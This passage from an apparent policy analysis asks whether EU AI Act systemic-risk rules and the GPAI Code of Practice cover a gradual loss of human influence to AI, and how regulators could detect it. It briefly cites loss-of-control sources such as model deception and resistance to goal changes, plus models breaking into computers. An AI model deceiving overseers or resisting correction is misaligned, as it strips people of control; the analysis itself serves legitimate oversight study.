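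The impact must also be able to spread across the value chain. One model's effects can spread through thousands of products into offices and homes. But if a hundred employers each decide to replace their managers with different models, the effects add up without spreading from one employer to the next.

The definition doesn't clearly require a single model to cause the harm. It refers to the capabilities of "general-purpose AI models" and to "their reach", in the plural, so the Commission could argue that it covers harm that such models cause together. This argument is useful but not decisive, because laws often use the plural for a category whose members must each meet the test separately.

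### Is the risk specific to high-impact capabilities?

The greatest obstacle to covering a gradual loss of human influence is that the risk must be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. A town hall could replace its clerks with a less advanced model, and recommendation algorithms far simpler than any language model already influence what people watch and believe.

Hacker and colleagues set out three ways to understand the word "specific". The table applies each of them to a gradual loss of influence.

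| What must be specific? | Does the definition cover a gradual loss? |
|---|---|
| The category of risk: weaker models must not pose this kind of risk at all | No, because weaker models can also replace human decisions |
| The level of risk: it must be significantly higher with the most advanced models | Yes, as long as those models replace far more human decisions than weaker ones |
| The capability behind it: the most advanced models must have it, but weaker ones may too | Yes |

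Hacker and colleagues would like a more open definition, but they conclude that the test based on the level of risk prevails. It matches the Act's general concept of risk, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm, and recital 110, under which systemic risk grows with capability. They reject the most generous test because the Act links high-impact capabilities to advanced benchmark results and large amounts of computing, which would make little sense if generating ordinary text were enough.

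A gradual loss of human influence could meet the level-of-risk test, because the thesis depends on AI becoming very capable. Kulveit et al. are concerned with AI that outperforms human experts in many connected fields. The chatbots of 2023 could do tasks such as drafting a minister's letters, but they were not capable enough to run a ministry.

This opening in the definition may not last. Suppose that in 2027 the most advanced model can take over 60 of the 100 kinds of decision a town hall makes, and a cheap older model can take over 20. The advanced model adds a lot of risk, because it can take over 40 more kinds of decision. Suppose that by 2029 the best model can take over 80 and a cheap one 75. Town halls can then hand over more decisions than before, but the best model adds only five kinds. The total risk has grown, but very little of it is still specific to the most advanced models.

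Hacker and colleagues describe a related "moving target problem". When better models appear, older ones can lose their systemic-risk status even though their use and risks have not changed.

Hacker and colleagues argue about discrimination that weak models are biased too, but the same bias can do more damage in the most advanced models because people use them more widely and trust them more. The Commission could similarly argue that officials might hand over more decisions to a model with a reputation for being right. This argument would work for a market leader whose customers do rely on it more, but it would be weak for an advanced model with few users if most offices preferred a cheaper one.

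### Could a court read the definition more broadly?

European courts interpret a law by its purpose as well as its wording. The Act aims to protect democracy and fundamental rights, and a judge who gave weight to that aim might hesitate to exclude a harm as far-reaching as a gradual loss of human influence from the definition just because a slightly older model could also contribute to it.

EU judges also try to give each provision practical effect, a principle known as *effet utile*. The European Commission's legal study of the Code uses this principle, though the study is about responsibility for risk within companies, not the definition of systemic risk. Applied to that definition, the principle counts against both a very strict test, which would leave the words "society as a whole" with little effect, and a very loose one, which would do the same to the word "specific".

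The Code states that it should be interpreted according to its purpose, so that it stays relevant as AI develops. This can't widen the Act's definitions, because the Code's glossary gives them priority if the two conflict.

Legal certainty is a strong argument for a narrower reading. A company facing a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover needs to know in advance what it has to do. It can test whether its model helps a novice make a pathogen, but it would struggle to say how much the model reduces Europeans' influence over their institutions, or how much would be too much. Carey already considers systemic risk so open-ended and shifting a category that it undermines the Act's aim of legal certainty. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* also discusses uncertainties about how to carry out these duties.

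The Commission could reduce the problem by using the broad reading to question providers rather than to punish them. Asking a provider to explain how it has considered growing dependence on its model does the company little harm, but a fine for failing to prevent that dependence would be much harder to defend unless the Commission had said beforehand what it expected.

Statements by the drafters and the Commission point towards a narrower reading. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these duties. They also asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". According to Hacker and colleagues, the Commission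 similarly assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities are specific or unique to the most advanced models.

The chairs were independent experts, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, so none of this is a ruling on gradual loss of influence. Hacker and colleagues tested the definition on discrimination, false information and environmental damage. They concluded that it covers discrimination and environmental damage but is harder to apply to false information, because more advanced models tend to make fewer factual errors. They did not test Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, although she is one of the three authors.

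### Is it a "loss of control" under the Code?

A signatory of the Code must always assess loss of control, so a gradual loss of influence would be much harder to ignore if it counted as loss of control. But loss of control concerns people's ability to control a model reliably. In the thesis, people lose influence over the institutions that use the models, which may happen even if every model obeys its operator perfectly.

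*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets the Code's definition beside the one in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of AI risks. In the Report's scenario, one or more AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This wouldn't cover many systems that each follow instructions but together make people unnecessary.

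The Code's definition might apply to extreme dependence. If a pension office has relied on one model for ten years and no longer employs anyone who can calculate a pension, its director can still shut the model down, but doing so would stop payments to two million pensioners. A strict reader would say that she has kept the ability to shut it down. A reader who considers the definition's purpose could answer that this ability isn't reliable if nobody dares to use it.

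The stricter answer is more natural, because the Code's examples of possible sources of loss of control, such as deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals, mostly concern the model's own behaviour. An office that depends on a well-behaved model has a serious problem, but the problem is more like depending on a single supplier than like an agent escaping control.

The Code's open-ended search for other systemic risks offers a better route. Its list of examples includes "concentration of power". That is almost word for word the danger the critics predict in the Alignment Forum notes, where AI leaves a few owners and officials with most of the power. The Code contains nothing so close to the original version, in which all humans lose influence at once, so the critics' version is easier to fit into it.

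The company then has to consider the six supporting characteristics in Appendix 1.

| Characteristic | Does a gradual loss of influence have it? |
|---|---|
| Grows with capability | Yes, at least until weaker models can do most of the work |
| Grows with reach | Yes |
| Materialises quickly | Usually not |
| Compounds or cascades | Yes, because losses in the economy, culture and the state can reinforce each other |
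| Is difficult to reverse | Yes, if the thesis is right |
| Lets a few actors cause disproportionate harm | Only if one or a few providers dominate |

Whether a gradual loss of human influence meets the Code's criterion for speed depends on what it is compared with. The criterion is whether a risk could outpace attempts to mitigate it. According to Carey, ChatGPT appeared almost two years after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and lawmakers had to add general-purpose models to a text already under negotiation. A change that took five years, though slow compared with a cyber-attack, would be fast compared with the pace of legislation.

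Irreversibility is the most important entry and also the most disputed. Kulveit et al. regard it as central to the danger, while their critics expect people to notice and correct the problem. A company has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it doesn't have to settle that dispute to do so. Lasting harm can be severe enough to deserve analysis even if it is fairly unlikely.

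A gradual loss of human influence matches four of the six supporting characteristics fairly well. But specificity to high-impact capabilities is an essential characteristic, and the supporting ones can't make up for it if it is missing.

If a company identifies a gradual loss of human influence as a systemic risk, the Code gives it a practical way to handle that risk. Signatories must set tiers based mainly on what a model can do for the four specified risks, but they may use different criteria for other risks if such tiers don't fit. For instance, a provider could decide that the risk is no longer acceptable if more than a certain share of public bodies use its model and have no tested way to work without it.

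### Three cases

Whether the definition covers a gradual loss of human influence depends on how many models are involved and how advanced they need to be. The comparison below uses a narrow and a broad reading of the definition. Under the narrow reading, the most advanced models must make the risk significantly greater than weaker ones do, and a provider is responsible only for harm its own model could cause. Under the broad reading, capabilities found in the most advanced models need only contribute to the harm, even if weaker models also have them and other providers share the responsibility.

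| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant model shifts voters' opinions | Covered if the model is clearly more persuasive than weaker ones | Covered |
| One provider's model runs much of public administration | Covered only while weaker models could not do the same work | Covered |
| Many firms and agencies replace human decisions using different models | Not covered | Arguably covered, but almost impossible to enforce |

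**One dominant model shifts voters' opinions.** If 100 million Europeans regularly asked the same assistant about politics, its answers could consistently favour one side. Changing the votes of one user in fifty would shift two million votes. This would harm democratic processes on a very large scale, and a single provider could be held responsible.

Less advanced models can have such a slant too, but the ability to persuade may be unique to the most advanced ones. A model that remembers a user's worries and adapts its arguments to them could be far more persuasive than one that repeats slogans. If tests showed that difference, the case would fit even the narrow reading of the definition.

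Signatories must always assess harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as a "strategic" distortion of beliefs or behaviour. A provider could argue that an accidental slant from the training data isn't strategic. That argument would gain the provider little, because the same slant would come up when it searched for other risks to democratic processes.

If the assistant is part of a very large online platform or search engine, a provider that complies with the Digital Services Act is presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the AI Act too. According to Hacker and colleagues, this presumption comes from recital 118 and doesn't hold if a significant risk emerges that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. The Digital Services Act already covers harm to elections, so the Commission might deal with the slant under that Act instead. Hacker and colleagues warn that this works only if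 someone assesses the model and the platform together.

Suppose ten member states come to use one company's model to assess taxes, award benefits and issue permits. Hacker and colleagues identify two kinds of systemic risk that apply here. A single model can spread the same error everywhere it is used, and AI built into public institutions can leave them structurally vulnerable. The provider would also have considerable power over governments that could not easily replace it.

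The broad reading clearly covers this case. Under the narrow reading, coverage depends on whether a weaker model could do the same work. If only the most advanced models can handle complicated tax cases reliably, the risk comes from their special capabilities. Once an older, cheaper model can handle them too, the provider can say that the risk no longer comes from its model's capabilities, even though the ten governments depend on the model as much as before.

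The provider would also point out that the governments chose to buy its product. The provider would still have a duty, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's use as well as from its development, but the governments' choice limits what it can reasonably do. It can't order a ministry to keep its officials, but it could help customers keep their staff trained and make it easy for them to switch suppliers.

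Some of these uses, including decisions about benefits, also count as high-risk AI systems, so separate rules on human oversight will apply to them from December 2027. Those rules apply to each system separately. An official may be able to overrule every individual decision even though the administration as a whole can no longer function without the model.

**Many firms and agencies let different AI models make decisions that people used to make.** A bank lets one model approve loans, a retailer lets another choose its managers, and a city lets a third plan its budget. None of the models is dominant, and many are much less capable than the most advanced ones. Each organisation has sensible reasons for its choice. Ten years later, people make very few important decisions.

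A gradual loss of influence caused by many companies' models together is the case closest to the thesis of Kulveit et al., but it fits the definition of systemic risk worst. Even in the Alignment Forum notes, the most sympathetic version of the thesis involves about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones adapting models for different customers. Weaker models can do much of the damage, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, and no provider's model could cause the loss alone.

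Under the broad reading, the Commission could argue that each advanced model contributes to a foreseeable harm to society. It would then have to say what each provider should do about that harm. If 25 providers each had 4% of the market and one withdrew its model, its customers would buy from the other 24, and people would regain almost no influence. A court would probably find it disproportionate to require each provider to prevent the whole loss, since no provider can.

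Hacker and colleagues include risks from several models in their own framework, but mainly where the models fail in connected ways, as when many banks' models all sell the same shares at once. Humans could gradually lose influence without any model failing, so their broader criticism applies more directly. They argue that defining systemic risk by the advanced capabilities of single models contradicts decades of research in fields such as finance, where researchers focus on how the parts of a system interact.

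Carey calls another part of the problem a regulatory "blind spot". The Act treats systemic risk as a property of models, while the systems built on them are mostly subject only to transparency duties unless they count as high-risk. The retailer's hiring tool would be high-risk, but the city's budget planner might not be.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that much of the work of managing this danger would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and provides for people who lose their jobs. The bank, the retailer and the city could each decide to keep people in charge of certain decisions, but Article 55 does not require any of them to mitigate systemic risk.

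## Could the AI Office and the panel detect such a loss?

The AI Office and the scientific panel probably could not detect such a loss if it were spread across many firms and agencies. Even if a court accepted the broad reading of systemic risk, they would see only parts of what was happening. Providers know how heavily customers use their models, and evaluators can measure what a model can do. But most of the evidence is inside the organisations that use the models, and the Office has few powers to investigate them.

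Take the bank that lets one model approve loans, the retailer that lets another choose its managers, and the city that lets a third plan its budget. To judge whether people were losing influence, an observer would need to know:

- which decisions each organisation has handed over;
- how often people overrule the model, and whether they would notice if it were wrong;
- whether the organisation could still do the work without it.

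The observer would need these facts from thousands of organisations over several years, because one bank's loan desk proves little about a continent.

The rate at which people overrule a model is easy to misread. If the bank's staff changed 12 of every 100 recommendations in 2027 but only 1 in 100 in 2030, the model may have improved, or the staff may have stopped reading. The bank could find out by slipping 50 deliberately wrong recommendations into the queue. Catching 45 would show that the staff's oversight works, while catching only five would show that it is mostly nominal. A checklist would only confirm that the bank's software has an override button. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works.

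### Provider risk assessments

*Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a provider that has signed it to describe in its model report how customers use the model and are likely to use it. The report must also explain the provider's assumptions about how other companies will build the model into their systems, and the foreseeable conditions in which the provider's case for accepting the risks would no longer hold.

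A careful provider could therefore write that it assumes banks will keep enough loan officers to check the model's work, and that it would reassess the risk if they did not. The Office could later check whether that assumption still held.

The Code also suggests interviews, surveys and community consultations about a model's effects on people. A survey of 500 loan officers would reveal more than any benchmark about who really decides. But the Code gives these methods as examples, and a provider would use them here only if it had already listed a loss of human influence as a risk.

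The assessment would still miss a lot. If the bank bought its loan software from another company, the provider's customer is that company, and the provider may not know about the bank. The city may use a cheap model outside the systemic-risk class, and then nobody has to write a model report about it.

### Monitoring after release

Signatories must keep gathering information about a model's effects once it is on the market. The Code's suggested methods include user feedback, regular talks with the people affected, and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs.

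Usage data could show a trend. If the bank used to send loan files one at a time during office hours and now sends 10,000 every night, it has probably automated the process. But the provider can't see whether someone reads the results in the morning. The provider can see more when it runs the finished product itself, because the Code then requires it to monitor the model as part of that product. For example, a company that sells its own budget-planning assistant could count how many proposals users accept unchanged.

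Incident reports would help little, because a gradual loss might never produce an event to report. The bank's model could handle every loan correctly while the bank lost its last employee who knew how to assess one. By contrast, the Office's first case, against OpenAI and Anthropic, began with break-ins that the victims or the companies could date and describe.

Outside researchers could fill part of the gap. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. A university team could use that access to study how readily people defer to a model, but it would still need the bank's permission to do research there.

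### Requests for information and evaluations

The Commission could ask providers which sectors use their models and how many customers let the model act without human review. In August it asked developers how they track use after release, so it may already hold some of this information.

One provider's answer would cover only its own customers. To see the whole market, the Office would have to send the same questions, with the same definitions, to all the main providers and add up the replies. If one provider counted a loan as "reviewed" when an employee clicked a button and another only when an employee opened the file, the total would be meaningless.

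CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed combining companies' forecasts of AI capabilities into one view of the industry. The taskforce could also combine their adoption figures, though companies would be reluctant to let rivals learn how many banks they serve.

Article 91 does not let the Commission send these questions to the bank, the retailer or the city, because it covers only model providers. A provider that has never asked its customers about human review can truthfully answer that it doesn't know.

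An evaluation under Article 92 could measure how one model affects people's decisions. Evaluators could give 200 loan officers the same files, show half of the officers the model's recommendations, and make some of those recommendations wrong. If the officers who saw the recommendations made far more mistakes, the model would be good at getting people to trust it when it was wrong. The Code lists related methods, including simulations and studies of how much a model adds to what people can do. The results would be useful evidence, but they would not show whether the bank still employed any loan officers, even if the evaluators had the model's weights and source code.

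### Must an alert name one model?

The European Commission says a qualified alert must concern a "concrete identifiable risk" from "a general-purpose AI model", so an alert about AI in general would not qualify, however good its evidence.

Article 90 does not require the named model to be the only cause of the risk, so the panel could narrow a diffuse problem to one model in one sector. If 40% of the EU's banks relied on the same model for loans and most of them could no longer assess an application without it, the risk would be concrete and the provider easy to identify. This approach fails when no provider has a large share of the market. If 25 providers had 4% each, the panel could send 25 alerts, but the Office could close each one on the ground that that model alone made little difference.

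The panel's rules don't limit the number of alerts. Each would need 31 votes and its own facts, so one alert for each of the three most widely used models would be realistic, but 25 alerts would not. The panel might try to name several models in one alert, but separate alerts would be safer because a provider could object that the facts about a rival's model were irrelevant to its own.

The second ground for an alert may be more useful. Under Article 51, the Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk if it has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The panel could argue that a cheap model had such an impact because tens of thousands of European businesses used it, without having to prove a concrete risk. If the Commission agreed, the provider would have to start assessing systemic risks, and one of the blind spots in the model reports would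 shrink.

The panel could also issue a general opinion. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* gives the panel the task of warning about "possible systemic risks" of models "in accordance with Article 90", so the stricter test applies even though the plural "models" seems broad enough to cover a diffuse danger. An opinion would fit better under the panel's wider task of supporting enforcement of the model rules, since the Act introduces its examples of that task with "in particular", which suggests the list is not exhaustive. The implementing regulation published by the European Commission lets members start such work on their own initiative.

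| | Qualified alert | General opinion | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it cover many models at once? | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Who has to agree? | 31 members | Depends on the panel's own rules | Three members and the chair |
| Must the Office respond? | Within two weeks | No | No |
| Does the public see it? | No clear duty to publish | Yes, with exceptions for secrets | Yes, who took part and the conclusions |

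For a loss spread across many models, the panel should begin with a hearing. It could invite banks, trade unions and city councils, which know things that providers don't. An opinion based on what they said would put no legal pressure on a company, but the Office could use it to decide what to ask in its next round of requests.

### Does the panel's work on socio-technical risks offer a way in?

The European Commission grouped harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks as one area of the panel's first work. Harmful manipulation covers a dominant assistant that shifts voters' opinions. A bank that automates loans has little to do with manipulation but fits the term "socio-technical risks" well.

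The panel should have people suited to detecting such a loss, since the title of the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) refers to experts on AI "and its impacts".

Panel members can propose topics to the Office, and dependence could be one. To start, the panel might define five or six measures, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that staff catch, and suggest that the Office include them in its requests to providers. The panel has already contributed questions to the requests about escaped models, and the Act makes work on tools and templates part of the panel's job.

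But the joint work area could give socio-technical risks lower priority than harmful manipulation. Every signatory has to assess manipulation, so the Office needs advice on it now, and CADE reports that the signatories' taskforce has also been discussing manipulation scenarios. No signatory has an equally clear duty to measure dependence. If the panel has time for only one study in this area, it will probably choose manipulation.

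### The ethics advisers on human agency

On 16 November 2026 two of the Commission's advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published a joint statement on AI. They write in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* that people, organisations and societies are becoming more dependent on AI. They see "new forms of societal and strategic dependency" as AI becomes part of government, business and essential services. This is close to the concern behind the gradual disempowerment thesis, though they don't predict that humans will lose their influence altogether.

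The advisers want the EU to safeguard human agency, meaning people's ability to make choices and act on them. They recommend stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses of AI that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. A bank's use of a model would be difficult to reverse if the bank had dismissed the people who could take over from it. The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies that build it.

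The abstract proposes continuous monitoring, independent evaluations, incident reporting, and learning from failures and near misses, which are all ways to track how safe and secure AI is. It contains no measure of human agency and no proposal that the AI Office or the panel track it. An AI system that never failed would also leave no near misses to learn from, even if everyone had come to depend on it.

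Humana (2026), in *When advisers say AI must protect human agency*, asks whose agency the advisers mean. In Humana's invented example, a housing clerk has 40 minutes to check a tool's ranking of 200 applicants. She can change any placement, but she has only 12 seconds for each one and can't see what the ranking left out. The applicants have even less say. A monitor that recorded only whether the clerk could overrule the tool would count this as human oversight and miss how little say she and the applicants have.

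On legislation, the advisers mainly ask the EU to enforce the AI Act and not to weaken it. They also ask for regulation to evolve with the technology, and the Commission could cite that request if it decided to interpret systemic risk more broadly.

### What other EU rules already record

Some of the missing information will exist elsewhere, mostly once the main rules for high-risk AI systems begin to apply in December 2027.

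| Rule | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight of high-risk systems (Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act) | Who oversees the system and how they can overrule it | How often they do, unless someone analyses the logs |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments (Article 27) | How an organisation will use a system, whom it may harm and how people will oversee it | Most private companies |
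| EU database of high-risk systems (Article 49) | Which public bodies use which systems | Private users, and systems that aren't high-risk |
| Platform risk reports (Digital Services Act) | Risks to elections, public debate and rights on the largest platforms and search engines | Decisions inside companies and public offices |

This coverage is uneven across the three examples. The bank's loan system is high-risk, and the bank must assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. The retailer's system is high-risk too, but an ordinary retailer doesn't have to make that assessment. The city's budget planner probably isn't high-risk, so none of the first three rules would record it.

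Organisations that must make an assessment must also send the results to a market surveillance authority and update the assessment if important facts change. For the bank, that authority would normally be the financial supervisor, while another body might oversee the retailer. Each would see only the results sent to it, and neither is responsible for combining them. The AI Board's group for these authorities could do so if its members agreed on what to count.

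The Commission could easily improve the data. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for the assessments until 15 January 2027. It could add two questions under the heading of human oversight: who makes the final decision, and could the organisation still do this work if the system stopped? Because the template follows the structure of Article 27, the Commission would have to phrase them as questions about fundamental rights.

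Companies that sell high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, includes an annex of "Indicators on user actions" in its guide to this monitoring. A count of how often users overrule the system would fit naturally in that annex.

### How could the EU widen the remit?

The EU has several ways to give the Office a clearer role in watching for a gradual loss of influence. The easier ones leave the definition of systemic risk unchanged.

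| Route | Who decides | What it could do | How hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | The Commission | Explain how it interprets "specific" and what it expects providers to consider | Easy |
| Revised Code of Practice | The experts and companies that draft it, then the Commission, with the Board's opinion | Add dependence or human agency to the risks that signatories consider | Moderate |
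| Delegated acts | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Bring more widely used models into the systemic-risk class | Moderate |
| Article 112 reviews | The Commission | Examine the problem and propose a change | Easy to start, but slow |
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Change the definition or give duties to the organisations that use AI | Hard |

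The Commission could issue guidelines quickly, but they would not bind courts. It could use them to say that it expects providers to consider growing dependence on their models, which would answer part of the complaint that companies can't know what the law requires. If the guidelines went beyond what Article 3(65) allows, a company could ignore them and defend itself in court.

According to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, the second draft of the Code listed large-scale harm to "human agency" among the further risks that signatories had to consider. The final list of examples does not include it. Drafters could restore the phrase in a revised Code, but companies could refuse to sign it. MediaLaws also warns that dealing with election interference through a code is risky, because providers have so much room to decide what counts. They would have even more room with human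 agency, which is harder to define.

The Commission could use delegated acts to change the computing threshold, add benchmarks and indicators, and update the criteria in Annex XIII. It could add a criterion for the number of public bodies that depend on a model. This would change which models are in the class, but not which risks their providers must manage, because the Commission can't rewrite the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) by delegated act. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act.

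The Commission can also add high-risk uses of AI through a delegated act, but only in areas the Act already lists, such as employment or education. It must consider every year whether that list needs changes. A city's budget planning doesn't clearly fit any listed area, so Parliament and the Council would probably have to add a new one.

The European Commission's *Article 112* sets a fixed timetable for the reviews. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By August 2029 it must review the whole Act and, where appropriate, propose amendments, and by August 2031 it must assess enforcement. The Commission must take the findings of "other relevant bodies" into account, so if the panel published an opinion by early 2028, it could influence the first two reviews. The Commission can also propose a change earlier if it considers one necessary.

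The EU can amend the Act quickly when governments want the change. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it on 8 July 2026 (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The original Act took more than three years. The Omnibus mostly delayed and simplified duties, which made it attractive to governments worried about competitiveness. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, but that harm has identifiable victims and few people defend it. A duty to preserve human influence would be much harder to agree on.

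The Commission should start with guidelines and a new criterion in Annex XIII, because both would bring in information that could show whether an amendment was needed. An amendment that extended providers' duties would miss much of the problem unless it also covered the organisations that use AI, since they choose which decisions to hand over.

### The case against a wider remit

A wider remit could distract the Office from dangers it can already see. About 40 people work in its safety unit, and they are dealing with models that have broken into other organisations' computers. If five of them spent a year studying dependence, the unit would lose an eighth of its capacity for urgent cases. Studying dependence could also draw the Office into a wider quarrel. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, warned in *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026) that the debate over AI risks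 was becoming divisive, with one side most concerned about weapons, cyber-attacks and AI that pursues its own goals.

The duty would also be too vague for providers to test a model against. Because a large fine would be possible, most providers would add several cautious pages to their model reports, giving the Office more to read but little new information.

The most serious objection is overreach. An elected city council may decide that a model plans its budget better than its officials did. If the Commission could treat that choice as part of a systemic risk, an unelected body would be judging how elected ones should govern, under a law meant mainly for the internal market. Monitoring can also be intrusive. To learn whether the housing clerk checks each name, someone would have to record how long she spends on every file, and her employer could use the same data to pressure her.

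These are good reasons not to make model providers responsible for preventing a gradual loss of influence, but weaker reasons not to measure it. The EU can count how many organisations have handed over which decisions without telling a city how to govern, and a sample survey doesn't need to track individual clerks. The AI Office wouldn't have to do all the counting itself. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, already surveys companies every year about whether they use AI and for what purposes, and could also ask who makes the final decision. Its survey covers businesses with at least ten people outside the financial sector, so it would include the retailer, but someone else would have to survey the bank and the city.
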